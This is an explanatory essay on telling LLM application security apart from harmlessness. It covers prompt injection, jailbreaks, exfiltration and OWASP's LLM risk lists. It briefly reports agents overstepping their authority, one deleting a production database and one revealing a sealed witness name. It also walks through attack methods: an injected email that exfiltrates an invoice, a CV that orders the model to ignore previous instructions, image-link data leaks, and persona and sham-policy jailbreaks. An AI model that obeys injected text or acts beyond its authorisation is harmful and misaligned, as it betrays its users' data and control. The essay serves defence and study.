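# Security of LLM applications and harmlessness of model outputs: how the two are merged, and what follows for defence

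## What do security and harmlessness mean in an LLM application?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in a text and continues it. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the reply, for instance by showing it to a user or running a command it contains. Chatbots, coding assistants and customer-support agents all work this way. An application is secure if it and its data stay under the control of the people entitled to them, even when someone tries to take that control away. Model developers call it harmless if the model produces no text and gives no help that the developer's policy forbids. Companies and researchers often report security and harmlessness failures as one problem, but an application can have one property without the other.

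### How the text reaches the model

An email assistant might be able to read its user's mailbox, search the web and send mail. When the user asks about the morning's messages, the application sends the model more than the question. The system prompt comes first and contains standing instructions that the developer has written in ordinary language. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a prompt describing the model as a "helpful financial assistant" with a concise manner. The system prompt is followed by tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the user's new message. Many applications also search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and add those, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

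The model's reply may be an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a function and its inputs, such as a request to read the inbox. The application runs the function, adds the result to the model's previous input and sends it all back to the model. Software that repeats this loop is called an agent. After a few rounds, strangers who emailed the user may have written most of the input.

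Before the model runs, a tokenizer cuts all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model takes these numbers as a single sequence and computes a probability for every possible next token. Markers in the sequence, which are also tokens, show where the system prompt ends, where the user's message begins and which part came from a tool. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that tool output enters the same stream as the system prompt and the markers, so a malicious tool result can imitate them.

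Developers train their models to give some parts of the input more weight than others. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, compiled a ranking from several vendors' documents. The platform's system prompt has full authority, the application developer's instructions have high authority, the user's message has medium authority, and web pages, retrieved documents and tool results have none. Under this ranking, a model should not follow instructions in an incoming email. But the ranking is a trained tendency, and no mechanism in the model enforces it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models represent the source of a passage. They wrapped identical neutral text in different role markers and trained small classifiers to recover the marker from the model's internal activations. They then ran the classifiers on real conversations with the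 markers removed or replaced with the wrong ones. The classifiers still assigned each passage to the role whose style it had. This suggests that the model represents text that reads like a user's request largely as a user's request, even inside a tool result.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which now has a cure. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. The cure is the parameterised query, in which the developer passes the command and the data separately so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs may never get a cure of this kind, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against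 Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, whereas natural language has no such grammar and developers have trained the model to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Many developers put delimiters around untrusted text and warn the model not to obey it. This is useful engineering, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), but it creates no hard security boundary. Some researchers want to change the model itself. In *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), a team trained two small models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, to take the system prompt, the user's text and the reply as separate streams. These models resisted injected instructions better than matching models trained on the same data in a single stream. However, the attacks in that test came through the user's stream,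 so it doesn't show how such a model would handle a hostile email fetched by a tool.

### What security protects

Confidentiality is one of the three classic aims of information security. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *CIA Triad* defines it as preserving authorised restrictions on who may access or disclose information. The US federal standard *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* defines a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorised disclosure of information, so a loss can occur without anyone cracking a password or damaging a file.

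Integrity, in the same glossary entry, means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. For an application that acts as well as stores data, integrity must also mean that the system acts and changes data only as authorised parties intend. NIST takes this wider view in its work on AI, where an integrity violation is an attack that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and in line with the attacker's. Availability means timely and reliable access. An attacker could harm the email assistant's availability by sending a message that tells the model to do a long, pointless task before it answers. NIST reports that researchers have demonstrated this technique.

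These aims concern assets, which NIST defines broadly as anything of value to a person or organisation. The email assistant's assets include the messages, the invoices attached to them and the power to send mail in the user's name. NIST also lists reputation as an example, which gives a company one reason to treat an embarrassing reply from its chatbot as a security issue.

The widest sense in NIST's *adversary* entry covers any person, group, organisation or government that carries out detrimental activities or intends to. A narrower sense covers an entity that is not authorised to access or modify information, or that works to defeat the protections around it. The choice between these senses matters for LLM applications. In the narrower sense, someone who uses the assistant to read his own mail is not an adversary of the mailbox, even if he wants help with a nasty letter.

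The last term is the trust boundary. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program with untrusted data on one side and trusted data on the other. Validation code controls which data may cross. The weakness is mixing trusted and untrusted data in one data structure, because programmers then lose track of which pieces they have checked. The entry dates from 2006 and concerns ordinary programs, but its description fits the input to an LLM application almost word for word, and the application works by mixing the two kinds of data.

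### What developers mean by harmless

The term "harmless" comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed calling an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A harmless assistant, as they describe it, is not offensive or discriminatory, and it politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. Ideally, it also recognises disguised attempts to get such help and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) states more briefly that the assistant should not cause offence or provide dangerous assistance.

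Askell and colleagues wrote that what counts as harmful varies with people, cultures and context, and that those who deploy an AI system must take responsibility for the definition. In practice, a deployer does this by writing a content policy. A company that sells software to thriller writers might allow a threatening letter as part of a novel, while a company that sells an email assistant would probably not allow one. An output that the policy forbids is a content-policy violation, regardless of who asked for it or whether anybody attacked the system.

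Developers pursue harmlessness mainly through refusal training and content classifiers. In refusal training, they fine-tune the model on examples of good replies, including refusals, and then adjust it using human judgements. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into harmful replies, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and to compare pairs of responses. A second model, the preference model, learned from these comparisons to score replies, and reinforcement learning then shifted the assistant towards high-scoring ones. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant. The trained model tends to refuse certain requests, and this tendency is spread through its parameters. A content classifier is a separate model that labels the user's input or the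 assistant's output as acceptable or not, so that the application can block what the policy forbids. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard as examples. Such a classifier is one kind of guardrail, a check outside the model that inspects its inputs or outputs.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and exfiltration

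Prompt injection exploits the single stream: an attacker writes text that overrides the instructions of the application or of its user. Damianakis and Psounis give a formal version. They write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the set of data segments, such as web pages, tool results and emails. The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as content. The attacker places a text x in u, which makes the injection direct, or in one of the segments of d, which makes it indirect. A yes-or-no function, JUDGE, decides whether the response R achieves the attacker's objective O in violation of the application's policy. The attacker then seeks the text that brings the probability of a yes as high as it will go:

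sup over x of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], where R is drawn from LLM(T(C, x))

Here T(C, x) is the input with the attacker's text inserted. The formula uses a probability because the model samples its output, so the same email may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The formula doesn't restrict the objective O, which can be to steal a file, delete an appointment or produce a paragraph of abuse.

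David C's example of an indirect injection is a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate who never touches the recruiter's system hides a sentence in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. NIST points out that the application's user is the attacker in a direct attack but the victim in many indirect ones.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or filters are meant to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works, so the two categories overlap but neither contains the other. Making a translation tool write computer code is an injection that breaks only the application's own rules. If a model has no system prompt to override, getting forbidden material out of it is a jailbreak but not an injection. An attacker can do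 both by overriding a system prompt to obtain forbidden text. NIST puts the aim of a jailbreak in a separate category, "misuse enablement", alongside attacks on availability, integrity and privacy.

Data exfiltration is the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system" (OpenSSF, *Exfiltration*, 2025). The email assistant can leak private data by sending mail. Web access can provide another route. NIST describes injections that make a model send a request containing private data to the attacker's server.

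### Two failures of one email assistant

In case A, the assistant's user asks for a letter threatening a former business partner with violence, and the model writes it. This violates the content policy, which forbids threats, and may seriously harm the recipient. Yet the assistant has disclosed nothing to anyone who lacked a right to it, has changed no data against the mailbox owner's wishes, and works as well as it did before. No text from a stranger has steered it. If the user has it send the letter, the message leaves from his own account on his own order. If the model had first refused and the user had reworded the request to get round the refusal, that would be a jailbreak. The mailbox would still be as private as before, though researchers disagree about whether to count the defeated refusal as a security failure in itself.

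In case B, the user does nothing wrong. A stranger sends him a polite business email asking for the latest invoice to be sent to an outside address. When the user later asks the assistant to go through his new mail, the application fetches the messages, including the stranger's, and adds them to the stream. The model produces one tool call that finds the invoice and another that sends it to the address in the email, and the application runs both with the user's permissions. This indirect prompt injection breaches confidentiality, because the stranger now has the invoice with the customer's name, the prices and the bank details. It also breaches integrity, because the account sent a message that no authorised person intended. NIST describes essentially the same attack, in which a model inside an email client forwards messages to an inbox the attacker controls.

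Qi and colleagues describe safety as mostly about the harm a system may do to the outside world, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Case A fits their description of safety, and case B their description of security.

No content policy forbids the sentences in case B. The stranger's email contains a request to forward an invoice, the outgoing message contains an invoice, and neither includes a threat, a slur or anything about weapons. A policy could hardly ban such a request, because the user may type the same sentence himself every month, with his accountant's address in it. To recognise the request as an attempted theft, the assistant would have to know that it came from a stranger and that the owner of the address had no claim to the invoice. The wording shows neither, so it is not enough for even a harmless assistant, as Askell and colleagues conceive it, to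 recognise the theft, though such an assistant arguably ought to recognise disguised attempts to get its help with one.

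## How can one tell a security failure from a harmful output?

Cases A and B are easy to sort. The threatening letter is a harmful output, and the theft of the invoice is a security failure. Other failures are harder to sort, such as when a user talks a chatbot into revealing its system prompt or an agent deletes a database while freeing up disk space. Researchers have proposed several tests for sorting such failures. The theft of the invoice counts as an attack on the application under all of them, but their results differ for other failures, especially jailbreaks.

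### What is at risk, and whether anyone meant harm

One test, from Qi and colleagues, is whether the harm falls on the outside world (safety) or on the system (security). Toxic text, bias and misinformation belong to safety when a model produces them unintentionally. Under security, they include the confidentiality of training data, chat logs and system prompts, and they treat both prompt injections and jailbreaks as attacks on integrity. One incident can involve both kinds of failure, as when an attacker takes over a system (a security failure) and the system then injures somebody (a safety failure).

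Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, look at intent instead, and explain why with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message m, which noise on the line may corrupt, so she attaches a checksum, S = CRC(m), a short number that anyone can compute from the message. Bob computes the checksum of what he received and compares the two. This catches accidental changes, but it doesn't stop Eve, who can alter the message deliberately and compute a new checksum to match. Against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which depends on a secret key k that she shares with Bob. Noise and Eve might damage the message in the same way, but a defence against noise doesn't stop an attacker who adapts to it.

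On this basis, Lin and colleagues class wrong medical advice caused by gaps in the training data as a safety failure, and a prompt injection that gets a model past its safety filters as a security failure.

But intent is often hard to establish. Qi and colleagues point out that people also give AI systems hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and mention the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. In Case A, the user who wants to threaten his former partner clearly means harm, but he doesn't attack the assistant. He asks for a letter and gets one. Lin and colleagues define AI security as resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", which seems to exclude him. Yet their security concerns for chatbots include people who deliberately use a model to write disinformation or malicious code, and he closely resembles them.

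### How the attack works

The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, sorts attacks by how they work. In a March 2024 post, included in his collection *Prompt injection* (2025), he complains that people keep confusing injection with jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection as a class of attacks on applications that join a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted input, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself. He insists that an attack isn't prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text have been joined.

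Concatenation alone can't make something an injection, because nearly every application joins its user's words to a system prompt. The email assistant in case A did this too, but the user's request didn't override anything.

Willison also describes an injection that had no attacker. A model that answered questions from the documentation of his own software was asked about the meaning of life and replied as a gerbil. The search step had found nothing more relevant than some old release notes, which contained the sample prompt "Pretend to be a witty gerbil", and the model followed it. He called this an accidental indirect prompt injection. Under the intent test, it would be a safety failure, but the application has the same weakness as in case B, where text in a document also worked as an instruction.

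Damianakis and Psounis distinguish injections from jailbreaks by the level of authority an attack targets. In their ranking, the model developer's hard rules and safety training form the top level, above the platform's system prompt. A jailbreak targets this top level, while an injection makes lower-ranking text override higher-ranking instructions anywhere below it. An attack can be both. Getting a support bot to recommend a competitor overrides the company's instructions but doesn't target the safety training, so it is only an injection. In the "grandma" exploit, a user says that his late grandmother used to read him napalm recipes and asks the model for a story like hers. If the model has no system prompt, this is only a jailbreak.

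The distinction between security failures and harmful outputs matters when researchers choose test data. Damianakis and Psounis kept harmful requests planted in a document, but judged 20 of the 24 attack templates in the Agent-SafetyBench test suite to be jailbreaks. An attack's style is little help in making the distinction, since many injections use personas and orders not to refuse taken from jailbreaks.

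Some jailbreaks also seem to exploit the same confusion about sources that makes injection possible. Willison, describing work on role confusion by Ye and colleagues, discusses a prompt that asks for drug-making instructions and includes a sham policy allowing them only if the user is wearing green. This can lead models such as gpt-oss-20b to act against their training. When Ye and colleagues rewrote such attacks to look less like the text typical of a given role, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

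### Who was entitled to what

Case B suggests also testing whether a reader can judge the violation from the text alone or must know who was entitled to what. In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that judging an agent's security always requires that knowledge. One of them reviewed all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two test suites for agents, and found for each an innocent situation in which a user might ask for the same action. An agent that sends passport and bank details to an outside address might be leaking them or helping with a visa application through an agency the user has hired. An agent that makes an outsider the owner of a software project might be enabling a takeover or adding a co-founder.

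This is good evidence that the text of a request can't prove an attack. It is weaker evidence that the text is uninformative, because one person wrote the innocent scenarios and needed only one per task. Some of them are not very plausible, such as the one that explains moving $30,000 in pieces of less than $10,000 by a down payment and a daily transfer limit. A filter that flagged such transfers might be right most of the time, though it would still have no reason to flag the invoice in case B.

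Largely the same team gives a formal version in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026). They describe the situation of an agent at step t as

Cₜ = (p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ, Eₜ, Sₜ, G)

Here p is the user's prompt, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of actions and results so far, Mₜ is the agent's memory and Eₜ is the state of the systems around it. Sₜ is the set of sources that have proved their identity, and G is a permission graph showing which source may access which. An action aₜ is secure or insecure only in relation to Cₜ. The email assistant could produce the same aₜ, a call that sends this invoice to that address, because the user asked for it in p or because the request came from an email whose sender is not in Sₜ.

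An action counts as secure if the instruction comes from an authorised source, the overall task is authorised, the action serves that task, and information stays within the permissions in G. Applying these four checks requires knowing which part of the input led the model to act. The researchers assume an "oracle" that supplies this knowledge. They acknowledge that a perfect one may not exist, since the answer lies in the workings of a neural network, so the definition is much clearer than any procedure for applying it.

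Unlike the invoice, weapon instructions can usually be recognised from the words alone. Siu and colleagues still fit them into the same scheme. The agent may not pursue the objective of making a bioweapon for anybody, so the overall task fails the check. If no user of a public chatbot is entitled to the answer, a reader can judge the text without knowing who asked for it. Other content rules fall between these two cases. A threatening letter may be acceptable in a thriller, so a reader needs some context to judge it, but doesn't need to know who owns which data.

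### Eight cases compared

The table applies the tests to eight cases. The researchers classified only some of these, and the other entries follow from their definitions. The "At risk" column uses Qi and colleagues' test, "Intent" uses Lin and colleagues', "Mixing exploited" uses Willison's, and "Type of attack" follows Damianakis and Psounis. The last column gives what a judge would need to know. In the system prompt and support bot cases, the user types the attack. In the weapons case, the model has no system prompt.

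| Case | At risk | Intent | Mixing exploited | Type of attack | Needed to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: user asks for a threatening letter | Safety | Unclear | No | Neither | Mostly the text |
| B: stranger's email obtains an invoice | Security | Security | Yes | Injection | Entitlement |
| User extracts a secret system prompt | Security | Security | Yes | Injection | Entitlement |
| User makes a support bot praise a competitor | Security | Security, unless a joke | Yes | Injection | Entitlement |
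| User jailbreaks a model for weapon instructions | Both | Security | No | Jailbreak | The text |
| Web page makes a summary abusive | Both | Security | Yes | Injection, possibly also jailbreak | The text for the abuse, entitlement for the hijacking |
| Model gives a false medical answer, with no attacker | Safety | Safety | No | Neither | Medical facts |
| Agent deletes a database by mistake | Safety | Safety | No | Neither | Entitlement |

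A security failure can be trivial, as with the support bot. Its praise for a competitor is harmless text that a review site might publish, and the company may lose no more than a sale. The company has still lost control of its bot, though no one can tell that without knowing whose bot it is.

The abusive summary is both a harmful output and a security failure, because the web page's owner controlled what the model wrote. A content filter could catch the abuse, but the owner would still have that control. The owner could as easily have told the model to leave out a safety warning or change a price, and the filter would have missed it because the summary would contain nothing abusive.

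The false medical answer exposes a gap in the entitlement test. Detecting a wrong dose requires medical knowledge, because the error doesn't show in the wording or in a list of permissions. The test only separates authorisation failures from all other failures, which include factual errors as well as forbidden content.

The hardest case is one that Siu and colleagues describe, in which a coding agent that has to fix a full disk deletes the production database. They count this as a security violation even though nobody attacked, because the agent was authorised to fix the disk but not to delete the database. They also count it as a violation when a legal research agent learns the sealed identity of a witness while helping one lawyer and reveals the name days later to a lawyer on a different case. Lin and colleagues would presumably call both accidents safety failures.

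Both answers have some merit. Denying an agent permission to delete the production database prevents it from doing so either by mistake or on an attacker's orders. But an attacker such as Eve would look for a way round the restriction, which doesn't happen when the agent simply makes a mistake. The entitlement test is a good guide to where a defence belongs, and in particular to which failures a text-only filter is bound to miss. Whether there is an adversary also affects whether the failure counts as a security failure in the usual sense and how strong the defence must be.

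### Is a defeated guardrail a security failure?

Of the cases in the table, the tests differ most on jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues class them under security because the attacker acts on purpose. Willison separates them from injection, and a reader can usually judge the result from the text, as with an ordinary content-policy violation. Qi and colleagues count them as both security failures and harmful outputs, and argue for the security classification from what the attacker has broken.

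They were responding to critics of jailbreak research. When a researcher demonstrates a jailbreak, usually by getting a model to explain how to build a bomb, these critics reply that the explanation is too naive and impractical to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues grant that the harm from the models of 2024 was moderate, but they argue that a guardrail, by which they mean refusal training as well as filters, is a critical property of the system. An attacker who gets past it has broken that property, whatever the model then writes. Researchers can therefore study attacks and guardrails without first working out how dangerous each answer is. Qi and colleagues consider this kind of abstraction fundamental to security thinking. They also expect it to be useful later, because models could do more harm as they become more powerful, and it is better to have learned how to protect a guardrail by then.

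The severity of the failure still depends on what the guardrail protects. In his 2024 post, Willison described the most common risk from jailbreaking as a "screenshot attack", in which someone tricks a model into saying something embarrassing and publishes a screenshot. He thought the worst case was a model helping with a real crime, such as making napalm, but he considered this theoretical and knew of no example. Models have become far more capable since then, as Qi and colleagues expected, so his view of the worst case is now a poor guide.

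His general point about severity still holds, and he applies it to injection too. An injection that makes a translation app talk like a pirate harms nobody, but the same weakness in an assistant with access to email can let a stranger get the user's password reset emails. By the same reasoning, the same trick may defeat a guardrail against swearing and one against instructions for a nerve agent, but only the nerve agent failure is an emergency.

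The two arguments are compatible. Qi and colleagues give a good reason to say that a protection has failed, but this doesn't establish who has lost something or how much. When the user of the email assistant rewords his request until it writes the threat, he defeats the developer's rule. A company can reasonably record this as a security failure of its model, but it learns little about whether strangers can steal its customers' mail.

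*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) addresses this problem with two separate evaluations. In the safety evaluation, testers send a hazardous request in plain words and check whether the response breaks a written standard. In the jailbreak evaluation, they rewrite the same request with an attack technique, such as role-play or an encoding, and check whether the system behaves worse. The letter in case A would be a failure in the safety evaluation, since the user asked for it directly. The change in behaviour between the two evaluations is roughly what Qi and colleagues want to study, which is how well the guardrail resists attack.

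The label may also matter in court. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company that installed no guardrails could be liable for the harm its model causes. If a company followed best practice and users bypassed its guardrails, a court might find that the users' attack broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues stress that the law here is unsettled. Still, a company may have a motive to describe a harmful output as the result of an attack.

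### How the words drifted

Some of the disagreement is about words. In *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* (October 2023), the security researcher Joseph Thacker complained that job adverts and online discussions used the same terms for different things. He proposed calling the whole field "AI security". Within it, "AI safety" would mean preventing AI from saying harmful things, and "AI alignment" would mean preventing it from killing us. His narrower terms included "AI application security" for vulnerabilities in applications, which often appear when developers attach functions to a model. In this scheme, case A belongs to AI safety and case B to AI application security, but both are AI security.

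Other writers use "safety" to cover both security and harmlessness. Lin and colleagues cite the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which includes malicious use under safety. Qi and colleagues note that Chinese and Russian each use a single word for safety and security (*anquan* in Chinese, *bezopasnost* in Russian). They also searched Meta's Llama 2 technical report and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five in a discussion of AI security.

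The term "prompt injection" has a messier history. Sander Schulhoff organised HackAPrompt, a global competition in attacking language models. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024), he recalls that he had understood prompt injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking as the special case of tricking it, usually in a chatbot, into breaking a company's terms of service.

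A conversation on X changed Schulhoff's mind about how to define prompt injection. Riley Goodside, who first publicised prompt injection, had posted a new attack that used invisible text. A user called Pliny the Prompter, relying on a definition from the company Lakera, doubted that it was an injection. Willison disagreed with that definition, and later pointed out that the one in Schulhoff's HackAPrompt paper, which had won an award at a major conference, was wrong too. Schulhoff said he "made one up" because the definitions in the hundreds of papers and posts he had read contradicted each other.

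His new definition of injection, close to Willison's, was overriding the original instructions in a prompt with untrusted input. He defined jailbreaking as getting a model to do or say unintended things through prompting. He left malice out of both definitions because researchers may need to jailbreak a model to test it on questions it would otherwise refuse. A revised version from December 2024, Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, limits jailbreaking to models without developer instructions. One of its examples of a jailbreak doesn't fit this new definition, because it is a prompt for ChatGPT, which has developer instructions.

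Willison compares coining a term to releasing open-source software, because somebody has to maintain it afterwards. In 2024 he suspected that it was too late to correct how people used "prompt injection", and he thought the confusion over its meaning did practical harm. Some people want models without safety filters, so that they can ask how to "kill" a process on a server without triggering a filter. They mistake protection against prompt injection for another form of censorship and dismiss it, although they presumably would not want a stranger to read their email.

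Definitions still vary in 2026. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) distinguishes injection from jailbreaking mainly by the attacker's objective, which is to hijack a system in an injection and to obtain forbidden content in a jailbreak. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also starts from objectives, but then describes injection as exploiting the mix of trusted and untrusted text, much as Willison does. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 list of LLM risks, as the vendor Pillar Security points out. Schulhoff used to hold the same view.

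## How do OWASP's lists and other risk taxonomies sort the two?

OWASP's definitions matter because auditors and corporate buyers treat its Top 10 for LLM Applications as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents. OWASP released version 1.0 of the list in August 2023 and the 2025 edition in November 2024 (OWASP, 2024). It released the third and current edition on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

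In a 2024 statement, OWASP limited the project to the security of LLM applications. The project's founder, Steve Wilson, had earlier promised a broader focus on "security, safety, and inclusivity" in his letter for a draft of the list (OWASP, 2023). Most entries on the list have kept to the narrower aim, but a few have not.

### The ten entries of 2026

Practitioners vote on the order of the entries in OWASP's list, and in 2026 OWASP also gave incident records a quarter of the weight. Prompt Injection has come first in every edition. Since 2023, OWASP has split Insecure Plugin Design between two other entries, merged Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption and renamed Overreliance as Misinformation. In 2026 it added no categories but widened System Prompt Leakage into Hidden Context Exposure.

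OWASP doesn't label its entries as security or content. In the table, an entry is "security" if its failures breach someone's entitlement to data, actions or resources, "content" if the fault lies in the output itself, and "mixed" if it covers both. The reasons draw on Respan's account of the 2026 text.

| 2026 entry | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | Mixed | Covers both the theft of an invoice and a jailbreak for forbidden text |
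| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | Security | Confidential data reaches a channel that nobody authorised |
| 3. Excessive Agency | Security | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
| 4. Supply Chain | Security | A model, dataset or add-on from outside is not what its supplier says it is |
| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | Mixed | Covers hidden triggers, but also fine-tuning that strips out a model's safety behaviour |
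| 6. Unbounded Consumption | Security | Attackers run up costs, slow the service or clone the model |
| 7. Misinformation | Content | The output is false or misleading, whether or not anyone attacked |
| 8. Hidden Context Exposure | Security | Outsiders extract system prompts, tool descriptions or internal rules |
| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Security | Flaws in a document search let one customer learn about another's files |
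| 10. Improper Output Handling | Security | A browser, shell or database runs what the model wrote |

Seven of the ten entries on OWASP's list are about security. Some of these risks can also lead to bad content. For instance, SC Media reports that tampering with the supply chain can result in biased outputs. But the tampering is a breach whatever the model then writes. No entry deals solely with hateful, violent or dangerous text, so it would be an exaggeration to say that OWASP has turned the list into a content policy.

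The entries also overlap, because some are attacks, some are design flaws and some are consequences. In Case B, a stranger uses an email to obtain an invoice. Prompt Injection is the attack, Excessive Agency is the flaw that let it succeed, and Sensitive Information Disclosure is the result. A company that counts its problems by OWASP number could count this theft three times, or count it once under an arbitrarily chosen number.

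### Jailbreaks in the prompt injection entry

The first edition of OWASP's list, from 2023, treated jailbreaking and direct prompt injection as the same thing. Its entry *LLM01* describes direct injections as "also known as 'jailbreaking'" and says they occur when a malicious user overwrites or reveals the system prompt. This definition doesn't mention safety training or forbidden content. Dangerous content appears in an example, where an attacker makes the model return "private, dangerous, or otherwise undesirable information". The example groups a confidentiality problem (private information) with a harmlessness problem (dangerous information).

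OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* distinguishes between prompt injection and jailbreaking, but now classifies jailbreaking as "a form of prompt injection" that makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. OWASP writes that injections may cause models to "violate guidelines, generate harmful content, enable unauthorized access, or influence critical decisions".

The rest of the 2025 entry is mostly about security. OWASP lists six typical outcomes, among them the disclosure of sensitive information and the running of arbitrary commands. The closest to harmful content is "incorrect or biased outputs". Only one of the nine attack scenarios mentions bypassing safety measures, which the attacker does by adding a seemingly meaningless string to a prompt. OWASP covers injection and jailbreaking in the same entry but says they need different defences. Developers can reduce injection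 through system prompts and input handling, while preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

In 2026 OWASP reworded its definitions but still classed jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. According to Respan, an injection is now an input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application developer did not intend, and a jailbreak is a direct injection meant to make the model violate its safety protocols. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* still lists "bias or other harmful content" among the effects of injection. Mentioning the developer is an improvement because it makes clear whose intentions count. But if jailbreaks are always direct, the definition leaves out harmful requests planted in a web page, which Damianakis and Psounis kept in their test data. The mention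 of an application developer also fits awkwardly with jailbreaks of a bare model, where there is no application.

A bigger difficulty is that the definition is so broad. OWASP accepts that an injection can be accidental, and one of its 2025 scenarios resembles Willison's gerbil. In that scenario, a company hides an instruction in a job advert to catch applications written by AI, and an unaware applicant triggers it by asking a model to improve his CV. Here text from outside did act as a command. But OWASP also counts cases where a user inadvertently types something that causes unexpected behaviour. Read literally, that could cover any prompt that gets a bad answer, including the request for a threatening letter in case A.

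The organisation's other guide to AI threats, the AI Exchange, is stricter. Its *Input threats* groups prompt injection with other threats in which an attacker crafts inputs to achieve malicious goals. The applicant with the CV would not fit that description, so a security team can cite OWASP for either answer.

### Why misinformation is on a security list

OWASP's 2023 list had an entry called Overreliance, which concerned people or systems that depend too heavily on a model's output. That is a fault in how an application uses a model. The 2025 edition renamed the entry Misinformation and, as Respan notes, moved the focus from the user's behaviour to the output. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defines the risk as false or misleading information that appears credible, and calls it a "core vulnerability" that can lead to security breaches, reputational damage and legal liability. In one scenario,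 a company's medical chatbot gives patients poor information and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP remarks that no attacker was needed.

Reputation and liability matter to a company, but they are too broad as reasons for putting something on a security list, because they would also justify an entry for threatening letters, which OWASP doesn't have. The link to security breaches is a better reason. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* explains an attack called slopsquatting, which OWASP discusses under Supply Chain. Coding assistants often invent plausible names for software packages. Attackers register those names in advance, and a developer who follows the assistant's suggestion then installs malicious code. The attacker exploits the model's error without ever sending the model anything.

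In the 2026 edition, OWASP relies mainly on a different argument, that once people or other software act on what a model writes, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" (quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). Invicti, a security vendor, imagines an assistant that checks a codebase, invents a serious flaw and files an urgent ticket, so that an engineer spends three hours looking for a flaw that doesn't exist. The error would do more damage if the assistant could also change the production system. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* adds that security practitioners tend to think about attackers and therefore underrate failures that involve no attacker.

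This is a good argument for making application developers responsible for the problem. They can require a check before an action takes effect, and a permission check works the same way whether the model was mistaken or manipulated. But the argument doesn't make a mistake an attack, and a check that catches most mistakes may still fail against an attacker like Eve. The argument also moves the entry back towards its 2023 version, because the fault then lies with the system that acts on a wrong answer without checking it.

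Misinformation, OWASP's only entry purely about content, concerns accuracy, a third property alongside security and harmlessness. A moderation filter would do almost nothing to prevent it.

### Output that a browser or database runs

OWASP defines *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before the application passes it to other components. The category does not concern offensive text, though its name may suggest it does.

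Suppose the email assistant shows its summaries on a web page, and a stranger sends a message that leads the model to include a script in a summary. If the application inserts the summary into the page unchanged, the user's browser runs the script as though the application's developer had written it. This is called cross-site scripting, and both the problem and its remedy long predate language models. The remedy is to encode the output for the place where it will appear. For a web page, the application replaces the characters that have a special meaning there, so the browser displays the script as ordinary text. For a database query, a parameterised query keeps the output from being run as part of the command.

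An application can also leak data without running any code. In one of OWASP's prompt injection scenarios, hidden instructions on a web page make the model add an image to its summary. The image's address points to the attacker's server and can contain the private conversation. When the user's software loads the image, it sends the conversation to the attacker. According to Invicti, OWASP extended the output handling entry in 2026 to cover software that fetches such images automatically and terminals that act on control codes in the text they display. Respan adds that the entry now includes insecure code written by AI assistants.

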